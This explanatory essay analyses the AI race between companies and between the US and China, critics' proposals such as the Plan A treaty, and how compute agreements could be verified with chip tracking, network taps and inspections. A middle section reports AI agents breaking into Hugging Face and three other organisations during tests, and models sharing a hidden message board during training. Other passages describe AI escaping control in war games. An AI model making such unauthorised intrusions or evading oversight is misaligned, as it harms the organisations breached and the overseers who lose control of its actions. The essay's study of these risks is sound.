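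A minimum testing period just before release may come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that a company's own use of a powerful model can endanger the public. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recommends checking for dangerous capabilities before staff use a model widely, and forecasting those capabilities before the company builds the model. Earlier in April 2025, Adler noted that AI companies use their own models to secure the systems those models run on, and he called on the companies to monitor this use for signs of deception. A minimum testing period would cover more of the danger if it began before internal use.

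*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that delaying a model's release reduces misuse in the short term but may leave society less prepared later, if people suddenly get a much stronger model than any they have used. This is a good objection to companies keeping their best systems private for a year, but it is less convincing against a few extra weeks of testing, during which the public would fall only slightly further behind.

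### Safeguards under pressure

Competition has also changed what AI companies promise about safety. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, found that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models grew more powerful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the institute's top grade was only a C+, for Anthropic.

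That February, Anthropic had changed its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's report "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is some of the clearest evidence for the critics, because the company openly made its caution depend on its position in the race. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model follows much the same rule. A supporter of the change could answer that a pause by one company would mostly have let a less careful one take the lead.

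AI models then carried out a series of intrusions that no one had authorised. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents had taken part. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a commentary on these events, says that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training. OpenAI found out only after the Hugging Face breach.

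The intrusions alarmed politicians and showed that two leading companies didn't fully control their agents. It is less certain that haste was to blame. People often set up tests badly when they are rushed, but careful people do it too, and there is no public evidence that another month would have prevented either company's failures. The breaches also happened during testing, so longer tests without better containment would have given the agents more time to cause trouble. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that release was no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests, Axios reported.

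OpenAI responded by pausing part of its training in August. Helen Toner, a former member of its board, called the pause a positive sign in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The article warned that market pressure would help determine how long such efforts lasted. The pause shows that a company can stop for a while during a race, at least after a widely known accident. A company has much less reason to stop over a danger that hasn't yet caused a public accident.

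### Spread and theft

In May 2025 Adler warned that AI able to help build biological weapons was coming and might soon be available from many developers. A careful company can refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious customers. Those protections don't help if another developer publishes a similar model for anyone to download and alter. Open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by only months, so a dangerous ability that first appeared in a well-guarded American system might be freely available within a year.

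Racing increases the risk of misuse because new kinds of attack arrive sooner, leaving hospitals, software companies and governments less time to prepare. Much of that preparation takes the same time however fast AI companies move. Axios reported that the Future of Life Institute gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the French company Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI, so the institute considers some of the developers close behind the leaders to be among the least safe.

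Competition also weakens protection against theft. A company competing with other American companies has little reason to slow its research to improve security, even if doing so would benefit the country. The race Aschenbrenner describes therefore depends on security measures that the companies in it are unlikely to adopt on their own.

Measures that reduce haste can increase misuse. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of AI companies to show that laboratories would slow to a safer pace if they all published their discoveries immediately, because none could get ahead. But foreign rivals and criminals would read the discoveries too.

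### How much of the haste comes from China

Most of this evidence concerns competition between companies, many of them American. The Financial Times said OpenAI was hurrying to keep ahead of Meta, Google and xAI. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*, which covered the Financial Times report, added China's DeepSeek as a source of pressure. That is plausible, since DeepSeek had recently impressed the industry with cheap and capable models. But OpenAI would still have had three rich American rivals without DeepSeek.

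In Gan's model of such a contest, three companies race from AI that can automate programming to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited how much of their computing power all three put into making AI more capable, the race would take 69 months and the chance would be about 4 per cent. Each company speeds up because it wants a commercial prize and bears only part of the harm if things go wrong. Removing the contest for the prize eliminates more than 90 per cent of the difference in risk between the two scenarios. That figure falls to 69 per cent if the full-speed race carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, and falls further if the two causes are counted in a different order.

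These figures are not a forecast, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by Kokotajlo's group and then set the strength of the contest to make the companies race at the speed he had assumed. The race in his model is very dangerous even though the model includes no contest between countries. The model can therefore show that commercial rivalry is enough to explain a dangerous race, but it cannot show whether that is the cause of the present one.

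The formula from Armstrong and colleagues allows a rough comparison. Suppose, as an illustration, that three American companies and one Chinese company are racing, with μ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and nobody sure who is ahead. The chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Taking the Chinese company out of the race lowers it to 33 per cent, so much of the danger remains. If the three American companies instead act as one team while China keeps racing, the chance falls to zero, provided the US and China are no more hostile to each other than the companies were. If enmity between the two teams is 1, the chance of disaster is again 50 per cent.

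The critics reply that rivalry with China sustains the race among American companies. A rule that applied to every American company would not put any of them behind the others. They could object only that it helped foreign competitors, and China is the competitor that matters. Whether sincere or an excuse, that objection can block the rule. If Washington and Beijing accepted similar limits, the objection would lose most of its force. A truce with China might therefore reduce the danger mainly by making it easier to regulate American companies.

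While some in the industry use China to resist rules, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September 2026 for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Voluntary restraint by one company would probably achieve little. In Gan's model, when one company slows down, its rivals slow down less than it does, so most of the benefit is lost. Gan expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed that month, to have no effect on speed, because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI.

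Supporters of racing can answer that the US should first get far enough ahead of China to adopt such rules without falling behind. Formal work partly supports this argument. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader becomes safer as its lead grows, and Askell and colleagues noted that a front-runner has less reason to trade safety for speed when the next company is far behind.

But a company can use that slack only if it is well ahead of its nearest rival, and for OpenAI or Anthropic that is usually another American company. The US was about seven months ahead of China for most of this period, yet testers got only days with some models, and Anthropic decided that it couldn't promise to pause. A larger national lead would do little for safety while American companies stayed level with one another. It might also make Chinese developers less careful, if developers take more risks when they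 are losing, as *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* suggests.

The government project that Aschenbrenner expects could create that slack by bringing the American companies under one authority, although Beijing might see it as the start of a bid for domination. A smaller step would be to require every American company to test each new model for 20 business days. The US would then lose about a month of its seven-month lead over China in released models. The loss wouldn't grow with each new model, because companies could work on the next one while testers examined the last.

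## What the critics propose instead

The United States could adopt a testing rule like that on its own. Most of what the former lab staff propose would also require China's cooperation, ranging from helping against bioterrorists to delaying superintelligence for a decade.

### Competing and negotiating at once

Brundage and Werner make the most modest proposal, a "dual-track strategy" in which the US would keep trying to lead in AI while working with China on a few dangers that threaten both countries. Washington would assure Beijing that it didn't mean to destabilise Communist Party rule, and the two governments would develop guardrails to keep either side's systems from causing a catastrophe.

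One of those dangers is misuse by people who answer to neither government. Brundage and Werner imagine someone using a language model with extra training in biochemistry to invent, make and release a new pathogen. As the leading systems improve, it becomes easier for others to build similar ones, so Brundage and Werner think the two countries would counter this threat better together. They suggest borrowing from the Frontier Model Forum, through which competing AI companies cooperate on safety.

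By April 2025, 58 countries had endorsed an American-led declaration on the responsible use of military AI. Brundage and Werner also want the Pentagon to back it with confidence-building measures, such as hotlines and advance notice of exercises, that make it harder for one side to misread the other. China has not endorsed the declaration, so Washington would have to negotiate the most important of these measures with Beijing separately.

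They also want the US government to pay for security work that helps everyone, such as fixing flaws in open-source software on a large scale. Chinese companies run much of the same software, so the work would protect them too.

Brundage and Werner cite the Cold War as a precedent. The US and the Soviet Union competed to sell nuclear power technology abroad and looked for military advantages, but they also signed arms control agreements and supported rules against the spread of nuclear weapons. Brundage and Werner admit that AI doesn't divide neatly into capabilities to compete over and safety methods to share. For example, a technique that makes AI agents follow instructions more reliably would make a Chinese military agent both safer and more useful.

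The dual track would limit some uses of AI but not how fast either country develops it. Each government would have to hold its own companies to the commitments it made. If the talks failed, the US would have lost little, because it would have kept competing throughout. But anyone who shares Kokotajlo's fear of an intelligence explosion within a few years will find this inadequate. Brundage and Werner count human survival among the two countries' shared interests, yet both countries could keep every promise in the dual track and still build an AI that nobody could control.

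### Shared standards and a hardened world

Adler would hold all developers to common safety standards, such as his minimum testing period. The standards would bind Chinese companies as well as American ones if both countries adopted them. If China refused or cheated, American companies would lose only a few weeks.

He pairs these standards with "hardening", which means making the world better able to withstand powerful AI that someone will eventually misuse or lose control of. Governments and companies could fix software flaws before AI finds them, or watch more closely for new diseases. A country can do this without a treaty, and the work remains useful if a rival breaks its promises. Better-protected communications would also reduce the threat to American nuclear command that worries Adler.

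Some threats are much harder to defend against. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thinks misuse by weak groups is mostly manageable, except for biological weapons, where attackers may keep an advantage over defenders. Hardening might also fail against a superintelligence that could find weaknesses faster than people could fix them. Adler himself thinks a good outcome might require containment, so he probably doesn't consider standards and hardening enough.

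### An alliance that controls the chips

In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe, another former OpenAI employee, proposed "Chips for Peace", a plan that depends much less on Beijing's goodwill. It is named after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme to offer other countries civilian nuclear technology. It would begin with the US and its allies, which dominate the supply of advanced chips. Members would regulate their own leading AI developers and share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out. They would also stop outsiders from undercutting these rules, partly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

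This resembles Amodei's entente, except that the members would have to restrain themselves as well as their rivals. The scheme could start without China's agreement. It would fail if China got enough computing power by smuggling chips, renting them abroad or making its own, because the members would then have slowed down while China carried on.

Kokotajlo fears that badly enforced export controls could also prevent a future agreement. Smuggling may leave even the Chinese government unsure where all the chips in China are. If Beijing then wanted a deal, it couldn't prove that nobody was using the missing chips in a secret project. He told 80,000 Hours that the US should either enforce the controls properly or repeal them.

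### The terms of Plan A

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, first tried to predict how a race would go. Its 2025 scenario "AI 2027" ended in either human extinction or permanent rule by a few people. "AI 2040: Plan A" starts similarly but then describes what the group thinks governments should do.

Plan A deliberately makes the American government unrealistically wise. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027" and wrote a little of Plan A, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the US makes only good decisions, while every other country acts naturally and tries to thwart the US when it has a reason to. The scenario is therefore an attempt to show that China might accept such a deal, but it is not evidence that an American president would propose one.

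After several alarming AI incidents in the late 2020s, the president does propose one, and China agrees. The deal has four principles:

1. **Buy time.** Governments ban intelligence explosions, so that AI improves at roughly the pace of the past two decades.
2. **Publish the research.** Companies publish the records of what happens in their training data centres, including how they build their models and what values they train into them. Data centres that serve customers stay private.
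3. **Let others catch up.** With the research public and no explosive progress at the front, companies in many countries can reach a similar level, so no company or government has a monopoly.
4. **Make progress reversible.** If the deal collapses, the two sides destroy the computing power they have built since signing it.

AI reaches the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s instead of 2030, and the governments hold it there. Even so, the economy grows by about 85 per cent in a year in the early 2030s, until governments limit growth to one doubling a year. By 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and a "citizens' dividend" supports everyone.

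Expert-level AIs spend these years working on alignment inside guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries watch them. If they solve the problem, governments give fully aligned AIs the final say over the gravest decisions, such as whether to launch nuclear weapons, while people continue to make policy. Otherwise, the pause can continue. According to Alexander, the scenario places this handover around 2040. It may be the hardest step for governments to accept, since each would have to trust a machine with the weapons that guarantee its survival.

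At first the deal covers only the US and China. Each regulates its own companies and can check what the other is doing. Within a year or two they bring in the other countries that have major AI programmes or are important to the chip supply chain, and the group becomes known as the Consortium.

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, considers Plan A the most comprehensive account of how things could go really well even if superintelligence is close and alignment is very difficult. In *total research transparency would be nice*, she writes that the countries would decide what to regulate mainly through published research. Each would see the other's work, object to anything that looked dangerous, and negotiate over whether to ban it.

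In an example the scenario sets in 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning while it works. This could be very profitable, but it would undermine safety tests, because a model could acquire new abilities after passing them. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The president calls Xi Jinping, they yell at each other and make threats, and Xi agrees to a ban if the US accepts one too.

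*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, argues that the deal is hardly an agreement because the two governments have no procedure for settling disputes. Its author asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". International agreements usually make conflict less likely by settling in advance how the parties will make decisions. The author suspects that the scenario leaves this out deliberately, since a procedure that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing.

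A member of the Plan A team replied that even muddling through case by case would be much better than racing in secret. That is a good answer to someone comparing Plan A with an uncontrolled race. But a government deciding whether to sign would have another worry, because Plan A would give its main rival the power to wreck its economy.

### How the deal would unwind

That power comes from the fourth principle. Countries would keep building data centres during the pause, so if the deal collapsed they could race much faster than before. Kokotajlo gave the example of a country that was a year away from superintelligence in 2029, when it signed the deal. By 2033 it might have enough extra computing power to get there in a month. The plan would deal with this as follows:

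1. Each country keeps a reserve equal to the computing power it had before the deal, which its rival cannot destroy.
2. New American chips work only while they receive a regular code from China, and new Chinese chips need a code from the US.
3. The US builds its new data centres in a country within China's reach, such as Mongolia. China builds its own within America's reach, perhaps in Canada.
4. If one side starts an intelligence explosion or stops letting the other see its research, the other can withhold the codes or seize the data centres. The staff would probably destroy the chips to keep them out of enemy hands.
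5. The first side retaliates in the same way, which returns both countries to roughly the computing power they had before the deal.

The team calls this "mutually assured compute destruction". The codes would be less violent, but engineers might find a way round them, so the foreign sites provide a cruder backup. Kokotajlo thinks that seizing a data centre in Mongolia would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at one outside Washington. He expects some countries to volunteer as hosts in return for money or influence over AI, and he isn't committed to Mongolia or Canada.

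Tom Davidson, a researcher who commented on a draft of the plan, doubts that the mechanism would work. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the new data centres to dry wood that piles up while people hold back a fire. In the scenario, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The Plan A team estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so a hundredfold increase makes it about 25 times faster.

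| Year the deal collapses | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time for one that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 12 months |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | about two weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | about 600 times | less than a day |

Software adds to the danger. Companies would publish algorithms that the Consortium then judged too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the deal could use them all at once.

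At these speeds, a rival that took several days to notice the cheating or reach the data centres might be too late. Meanwhile, the cheating country could copy its best AI to another site, disable the codes and send troops to defend its buildings. The problem gets harder when other countries catch up. If Europe put some of its data centres within America's reach and some within China's, the US couldn't stop a European intelligence explosion without Chinese help.

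Davidson worries most that a government wouldn't use the mechanism even if it could. In a nuclear stand-off, fear of retaliation stops each side from attacking. Under Plan A, the same fear could stop a country from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy its data centres in return. Forethought's figures suggest that China would have an especially strong reason to hold back. In 2040 the US would have 35 per cent of the world's computing power and China 20 per cent, but the US would hold 80 per cent of the protected reserves and China only 8 per cent. If China punished the US, its computing power would fall from more than half that of the US to a tenth.

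Destroying the data centres might not be enough either, because a country with chip factories and billions of robots could quickly rebuild them. Plan A therefore also puts factories and robots where the rival could destroy them, and Davidson thinks a government would have to destroy most of the physical economy to enforce the deal.

Kokotajlo accepts that the cost of destroying data centres would be huge and thinks it should be, so that nobody does it over a trade dispute. He expects a country to accept that cost if it believes it is about to lose all its power. If it isn't frightened enough to act, he argues, the danger is probably smaller, and the world will at least have had several more years to prepare. This answer depends on governments judging the danger correctly and quickly. His greatest worry about the plan is that regulators will approve something that turns out to be very dangerous.

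Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy before anyone could stop it.

His other suggestion is to ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. If this deal collapsed, countries would need years to build the computing power for a very fast intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo called the idea a "very reasonable alternative" but gave several reasons for preferring his own version:

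- Nobody can uninvent an algorithm, whereas people can destroy a data centre.
- New kinds of AI may break existing safety methods, while larger versions of familiar ones are only slightly riskier.
- A safer design might need ten times as much computing power, which a country could afford only if it had kept building.

Davidson isn't sure which version is safer, but he would start with software because governments could change course later. They could add data centres if new algorithms proved too risky, but would be very reluctant to demolish data centres and factories that had become enormously valuable. That is a good reason for governments to start with software if they don't yet know whether they can detect cheating in time. The argument is weaker if a new algorithm turns out to be dangerous in itself, because then they couldn't go back.

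### Cheating, the American lead and government power

A government could also cheat on a small scale from the beginning. Alexander writes that the Plan A team expects the two countries to find about 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In the team's hypothetical example, the Chinese government hides smuggled chips under a hydroelectric power station. The team calculates that a secret project using the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

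The estimate of a fivefold change in research speed for each tenfold change in computing power gives a similar answer. With 1.5 per cent of China's chips, a secret project's research would be about 19 times slower. An intelligence explosion that took a year on all of the chips would take about 19 years on the hidden ones, but one that took a month would take about 19 months.

Kokotajlo argues that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence quickly should also think that today's giant data centres could do it almost at once, and should be even more afraid of the present race. He is right, but that doesn't make Plan A safe if a small hidden project could succeed so quickly. The open projects would be holding back while the hidden one caught up, and the hidden one could use all the research they published. He answers that governments could adjust the speed of the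 open projects to keep them ahead, which would mean shortening the pause.

Others object to publishing the research at all. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement feared that researchers would discover a method that needed little computing power, and wanted to restrict what researchers could tell one another. Kokotajlo replied that such limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, though he was open to stricter rules if they became politically possible. Another reader pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of the method, each could use it secretly and neither could trust the other not to.

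Publishing the research would also give away much of the American lead. China would get American algorithms, and its computing power would rise from a tenth of America's to more than half. Forethought warns that if the deal collapsed and neither side destroyed the new data centres, China's industrial strength might help it win the race and create a global dictatorship. Davidson still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it would increase the chance of Chinese domination.

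Kokotajlo thinks a small lead would matter much less without an intelligence explosion. He also argues that anyone who wants the US to win because it is a democracy should worry about whether it would remain one. Aschenbrenner trusts the Constitution to protect American democracy, whereas Kokotajlo would rather make sure nobody gets far enough ahead to threaten it. Plan A therefore asks Americans to give up the lead that Brundage and Werner's dual track would protect.

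The country that is behind has more to gain from such a deal, but it may not think it is behind. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that China leads the US in producing batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other things, and doubts that China would accept such an invasive deal to avoid a decline it may not expect. Kokotajlo agrees that Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side. He thinks they could change their minds if they came to fear losing control of AI or realised that America's advantage in chips would keep them behind. When 80,000 Hours asked which country was less likely to want a deal, he tentatively chose the US, because a country in the lead tends to think things are going well.

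The same critic also thinks the deal would make it easy for governments to spy on their citizens. Inspectors would tap the cables in data centres and could read what passed through them, when people would be using AI for business, politics and much of their private lives. The plan would guarantee that companies kept no record of customers' data, but only for computing power equal to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips worldwide. It would allow the equivalent of 100 million more with weaker protection and 100 billion with none. If the world used its full allowance, only about a millionth of its AI computing power would carry the strongest guarantee. The plan would also ban new advanced open-weight models, which people could otherwise run privately on their own machines.

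The team replied that Plan A would still work with far more private computing and without the ban on open-weight models. They added that surveillance could be worse if a few companies or governments controlled AI in secret. Allowing more private use would answer part of the objection, but governments would still have little reason to respect that privacy. Each country could punish the other for an intelligence explosion, but neither would gain much by punishing the other for reading its own citizens' messages.

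The deal would also increase governments' power over AI companies. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought politicians who believed in superintelligence would simply take over the companies. Kokotajlo thinks publishing research would make it harder for a president to train AI to serve his own interests, because others could see him doing it. The follow-up post *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* considers reforms to American government, from hiring more technical experts to rewriting parts of the constitution. If the plan needed constitutional amendments, it would have trouble meeting a deadline in the late 2020s.

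### The costs of a long pause

Governments could also stop AI development completely instead of slowing it, an option the Plan A team calls Plan S and treats as a serious alternative. Kokotajlo prefers his own plan mainly because he doesn't expect a halt to last, and once it ended, the race would resume at full speed. He told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to Plan S if it proved more practical and more stable.

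Astral Codex Ten gives four reasons to finish within a decade or two:

- Treaties tend to fall apart. The nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, but the last of them expired in 2026.
- A secret project with few chips could eventually succeed.
- Chips and algorithms will keep improving, until people can train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors to find.
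- Aligned AI might prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters, so a long delay leaves people exposed to them.

People who oppose any slowdown usually worry about lost growth and delayed cures. Alexander replies that Plan A would bring growth and cures much sooner than most of them expect, including a cure for cancer by 2035. His reply depends on the team's forecast that expert-level AI will transform the economy. If AI turned out to be much less powerful, Plan A would delay modest benefits to prevent a danger that was also smaller than feared. Alexander accepts that in that case he would be wrong about everything.

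### The odds, and a different first step

The team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo estimates a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if it does, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together, these figures give a 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. He later changed his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt it, according to Lawfare's announcement of a podcast with him, but the announcement doesn't give the new figure.

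He defends the plan as the least bad one he knows and expects ideas that seem impossible today to become possible in a crisis. His group has run about 100 war games in which players act out the development of advanced AI. In many games, the US and China agreed to shut down AI, but usually only after a superintelligent system had escaped human control. He takes some hope from the US–Soviet alliance in the Second World War, which seemed impossible until Germany invaded the Soviet Union. But that invasion was obvious, while governments might disagree about whether an AI system was dangerous until it was too late.

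Kokotajlo has also changed his mind about what the US should do first. Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, argued that domestic concerns might shape AI policy more than rivalry with China. Kokotajlo came to agree that Plan A had conceded too much by assuming that the US couldn't regulate AI until China did the same. He now thinks the US should start by regulating its own companies and seek a deal if China races ahead.

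He tentatively suggests making the leading companies use about 80 per cent of their computing power for customers and only 20 per cent for research and training. He thinks they currently use perhaps half for research and training, and that the rule would slow progress by 25 to 50 per cent. The team's estimate for an intelligence explosion gives a similar result, a slowdown of about 47 per cent if research computing were cut from a half to a fifth. Officials could enforce the rule without understanding the research, because they would only have to check roughly what each data centre was doing. Customers would benefit because companies would have more computing power to sell them.

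China would catch up a little, but Kokotajlo, like ChinaTalk, expects a US slowdown to slow Chinese companies too. This version of his plan is closer to Adler's common standards than to a treaty that puts American data centres in Mongolia. It fits Brundage and Werner's strategy less well, because the US would slow down before China had promised anything. If China raced ahead anyway, Washington would have to propose Plan A with a smaller lead to bargain with.

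## Whether the US and China could verify an agreement

If Washington did propose something like Plan A, neither government would take the other's word that it was complying. Adler admitted in May 2025 that researchers had paid little attention to how either could check, and this was a serious weakness in his case. Researchers have done a good deal of work on the problem since. In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) examined it in *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report that Brundage co-wrote. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, has drafted an agreement and designed a monitoring system, and engineers elsewhere have started building prototypes.

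To verify an agreement, the two governments would have to find out where the AI chips are, how large data centres are using them, and whether anyone is running a secret project. They might also need to check companies' claims about the AI itself, such as that they trained a model in a permitted way and that it passed certain tests.

### Counting the chips

The simplest step would be for each government to declare its large data centres, how many chips each one holds and what they are for. Some AI companies already report to the authorities at home. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the EU, the US and China have all introduced laws or initiatives that require developers to document what their systems can do, although such reports can't replace outside checks.

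Reporting to a rival is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the US and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about dangerous AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its own big AI companies report serious incidents.

A declaration is useful even from a government that nobody trusts, because inspectors can try to disprove it. If Beijing declares 40,000 chips at a site and inspectors count 30,000, Beijing has to explain where the other 10,000 are.

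Governments could also track chips from the factory. The United Nations estimated that one company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A would use this bottleneck by having the US and China order the few companies that design or make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. Both countries would also send auditors to the factories and use the manufacturers' customer records to trace chips already sold.

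Part of this system already exists, since the US licenses exports of advanced chips. But the US uses licensing to keep chips away from China, and it tightened the rules again on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A joint system would need Chinese companies to reveal where their smuggled chips are, which they would be unlikely to do without an amnesty.

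Chips could also report their own location. A chip with a secret key would answer coded signals from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply within five milliseconds means the chip is no more than 750 kilometres from the server. This method wouldn't find chips that lack the feature or whose owners never connect them to an outside network.

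*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares such location checks with a low-tech alternative. Inspectors would visit data centres, count the chips and put up security cameras to make sure that none were removed. Governments could start this immediately, without new technology, if they let the inspectors in.

Satellite images can help inspectors decide where to go. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check, because company publications alone don't reliably show what is being built. Epoch AI already tracks the largest data centres.

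### Seeing what the chips are doing

A camera can show that 30,000 chips are still in their racks, but not whether they are answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that occasional audits wouldn't solve this. A company could do a month of forbidden work between monthly visits, or convince an auditor that dangerous training was harmless safety research. Plan A would instead publish research logs in real time so that rival companies and foreign governments could quickly spot anything suspicious, though the logs' reliability would depend on the equipment recording them.

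Much of the proposed equipment relies on the fact that training a model moves far more data than running a finished one. During training, thousands of chips work on the same model and keep exchanging huge numerical updates, while a finished model answering a question mostly takes in and produces text. Governments could therefore require slow connections between the racks in any data centre that only serves customers.

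For example, an update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, is a million megabytes. Sending it over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second would take about 28 hours, and ordinary training needs a great many updates. Some newer training methods exchange updates less often, which makes the limit less effective, but nobody yet knows how well they would work for the largest models.

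Inspectors could also install network taps, devices that copy whatever passes along a cable. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* uses taps to collect evidence and a separate, isolated system to evaluate it. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains how this kind of design could protect secrets:

1. The taps record the data centre's traffic. The country under inspection keeps the records, which contain business secrets and customers' data.
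2. The inspectors receive only a hash of each record, a short code calculated from its contents. If the host later changed the record, the code would no longer match.
3. The inspectors choose some records at random, and the host has to enter them into a secure computer system that both sides have agreed on.
4. That system repeats the original calculations and checks the results against the records.
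5. The inspectors learn the outcome in a format that both sides chose beforehand, and nothing else.

Random checks can catch large-scale cheating with relatively few tests. If 1 per cent of the records conceal forbidden work and inspectors test 500 records at random, the chance that they miss all of it is 0.99^500, or less than 1 per cent.

Inspectors would fear that the host country had tampered with the network taps, and the host would fear that the inspectors were using them to spy. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, suggests making the taps simple enough for people to examine physically and leaving complicated checks to other machines. The host could also monitor everything the taps sent out.

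Scott Alexander estimated on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026 that the monitoring technology was one to two years away. He had recently recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the work but may be biased in its favour.

A progress report from Amodo Design, a hardware company building prototypes for Plan A's approach, was less encouraging. According to *Fides*, an open-source test version of a network tap, only four of the 17 engineering tasks Amodo assessed were active, and most of the others had not started or were not on track.

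Memory is a particular difficulty. Inspectors would like to wipe each rack regularly so that a forbidden model couldn't gradually accumulate there between checks. In an early test by Amodo, wiping one rack in a way the company could prove took about 24 hours and appeared to leave more than 100 terabytes untouched. According to hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, Plan A accepts that slow progress on verification would make the plan riskier, more frantic and more expensive.

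### Whistleblowers and spies

Monitoring equipment works only in data centres that inspectors know about. To find the others, governments would depend on informants and intelligence agencies. The United Nations recommends protecting whistleblowers so that employees can give credible evidence about what AI companies are doing. Such protection would probably help China more than the US. An American engineer could go to a journalist or a member of Congress, while a Chinese engineer on a secret state project would risk prison. The US might have to offer Chinese engineers asylum to get the same benefit.

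Intelligence agencies already search for secret weapons programmes, and a large AI project would leave many signs for them to look for. In the Plan A scenario, the hidden Chinese project has computing power equal to about 500,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, that many H100s would draw about 700 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Newer chips would need less electricity for the same work, but the project would still need builders, equipment and specialists, who would stop publishing.

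Plan A predicts that by 2040 better monitoring and reliable lie detectors would make governments very confident that no such project existed. Aschenbrenner, however, counted near-perfect lie detectors among the tools that could make a dictatorship permanent.

### What Plan A's figures rest on

80,000 Hours gives three figures to support Plan A's claim that verification is feasible. About 99 per cent of the compute that matters for AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

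The 99 per cent figure comes from the AI Futures Project's own study of the world's compute, and Kokotajlo called it a bit uncertain. The other 1 per cent is in places such as laptops and small companies' servers. These chips would be hard to use together. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says the largest successful training run on decentralised hardware had reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of leading models.

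But this figure doesn't show how much a government could hide, because a dishonest government would leave a large data centre off its list. The team's estimate that the two countries could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips is more relevant. The team assumes that the biggest sites use too much electricity to hide and that sales records would lead inspectors to most of the rest. No government has tested this estimate against a state trying to deceive inspectors.

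80,000 Hours gives no breakdown of the costs, so they are harder to judge. The figures are consistent with each other if governments had to equip about $1 trillion worth of data centres, since $1 billion to $10 billion is 0.1 to 1 per cent of that. A company building a $10 billion data centre would pay $10 million to $100 million, which is unlikely to stop it from building. But engineers can't accurately price equipment that they haven't finished designing. The performance lost to slower connections and repeated calculations might also be worth more than the price of the hardware.

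### How long a hidden project would take

Suppose that training a dangerous AI system would take three months with 10 per cent of the world's compute. A hidden project with 1 per cent would need 30 months, which would give inspectors a long time to find it.

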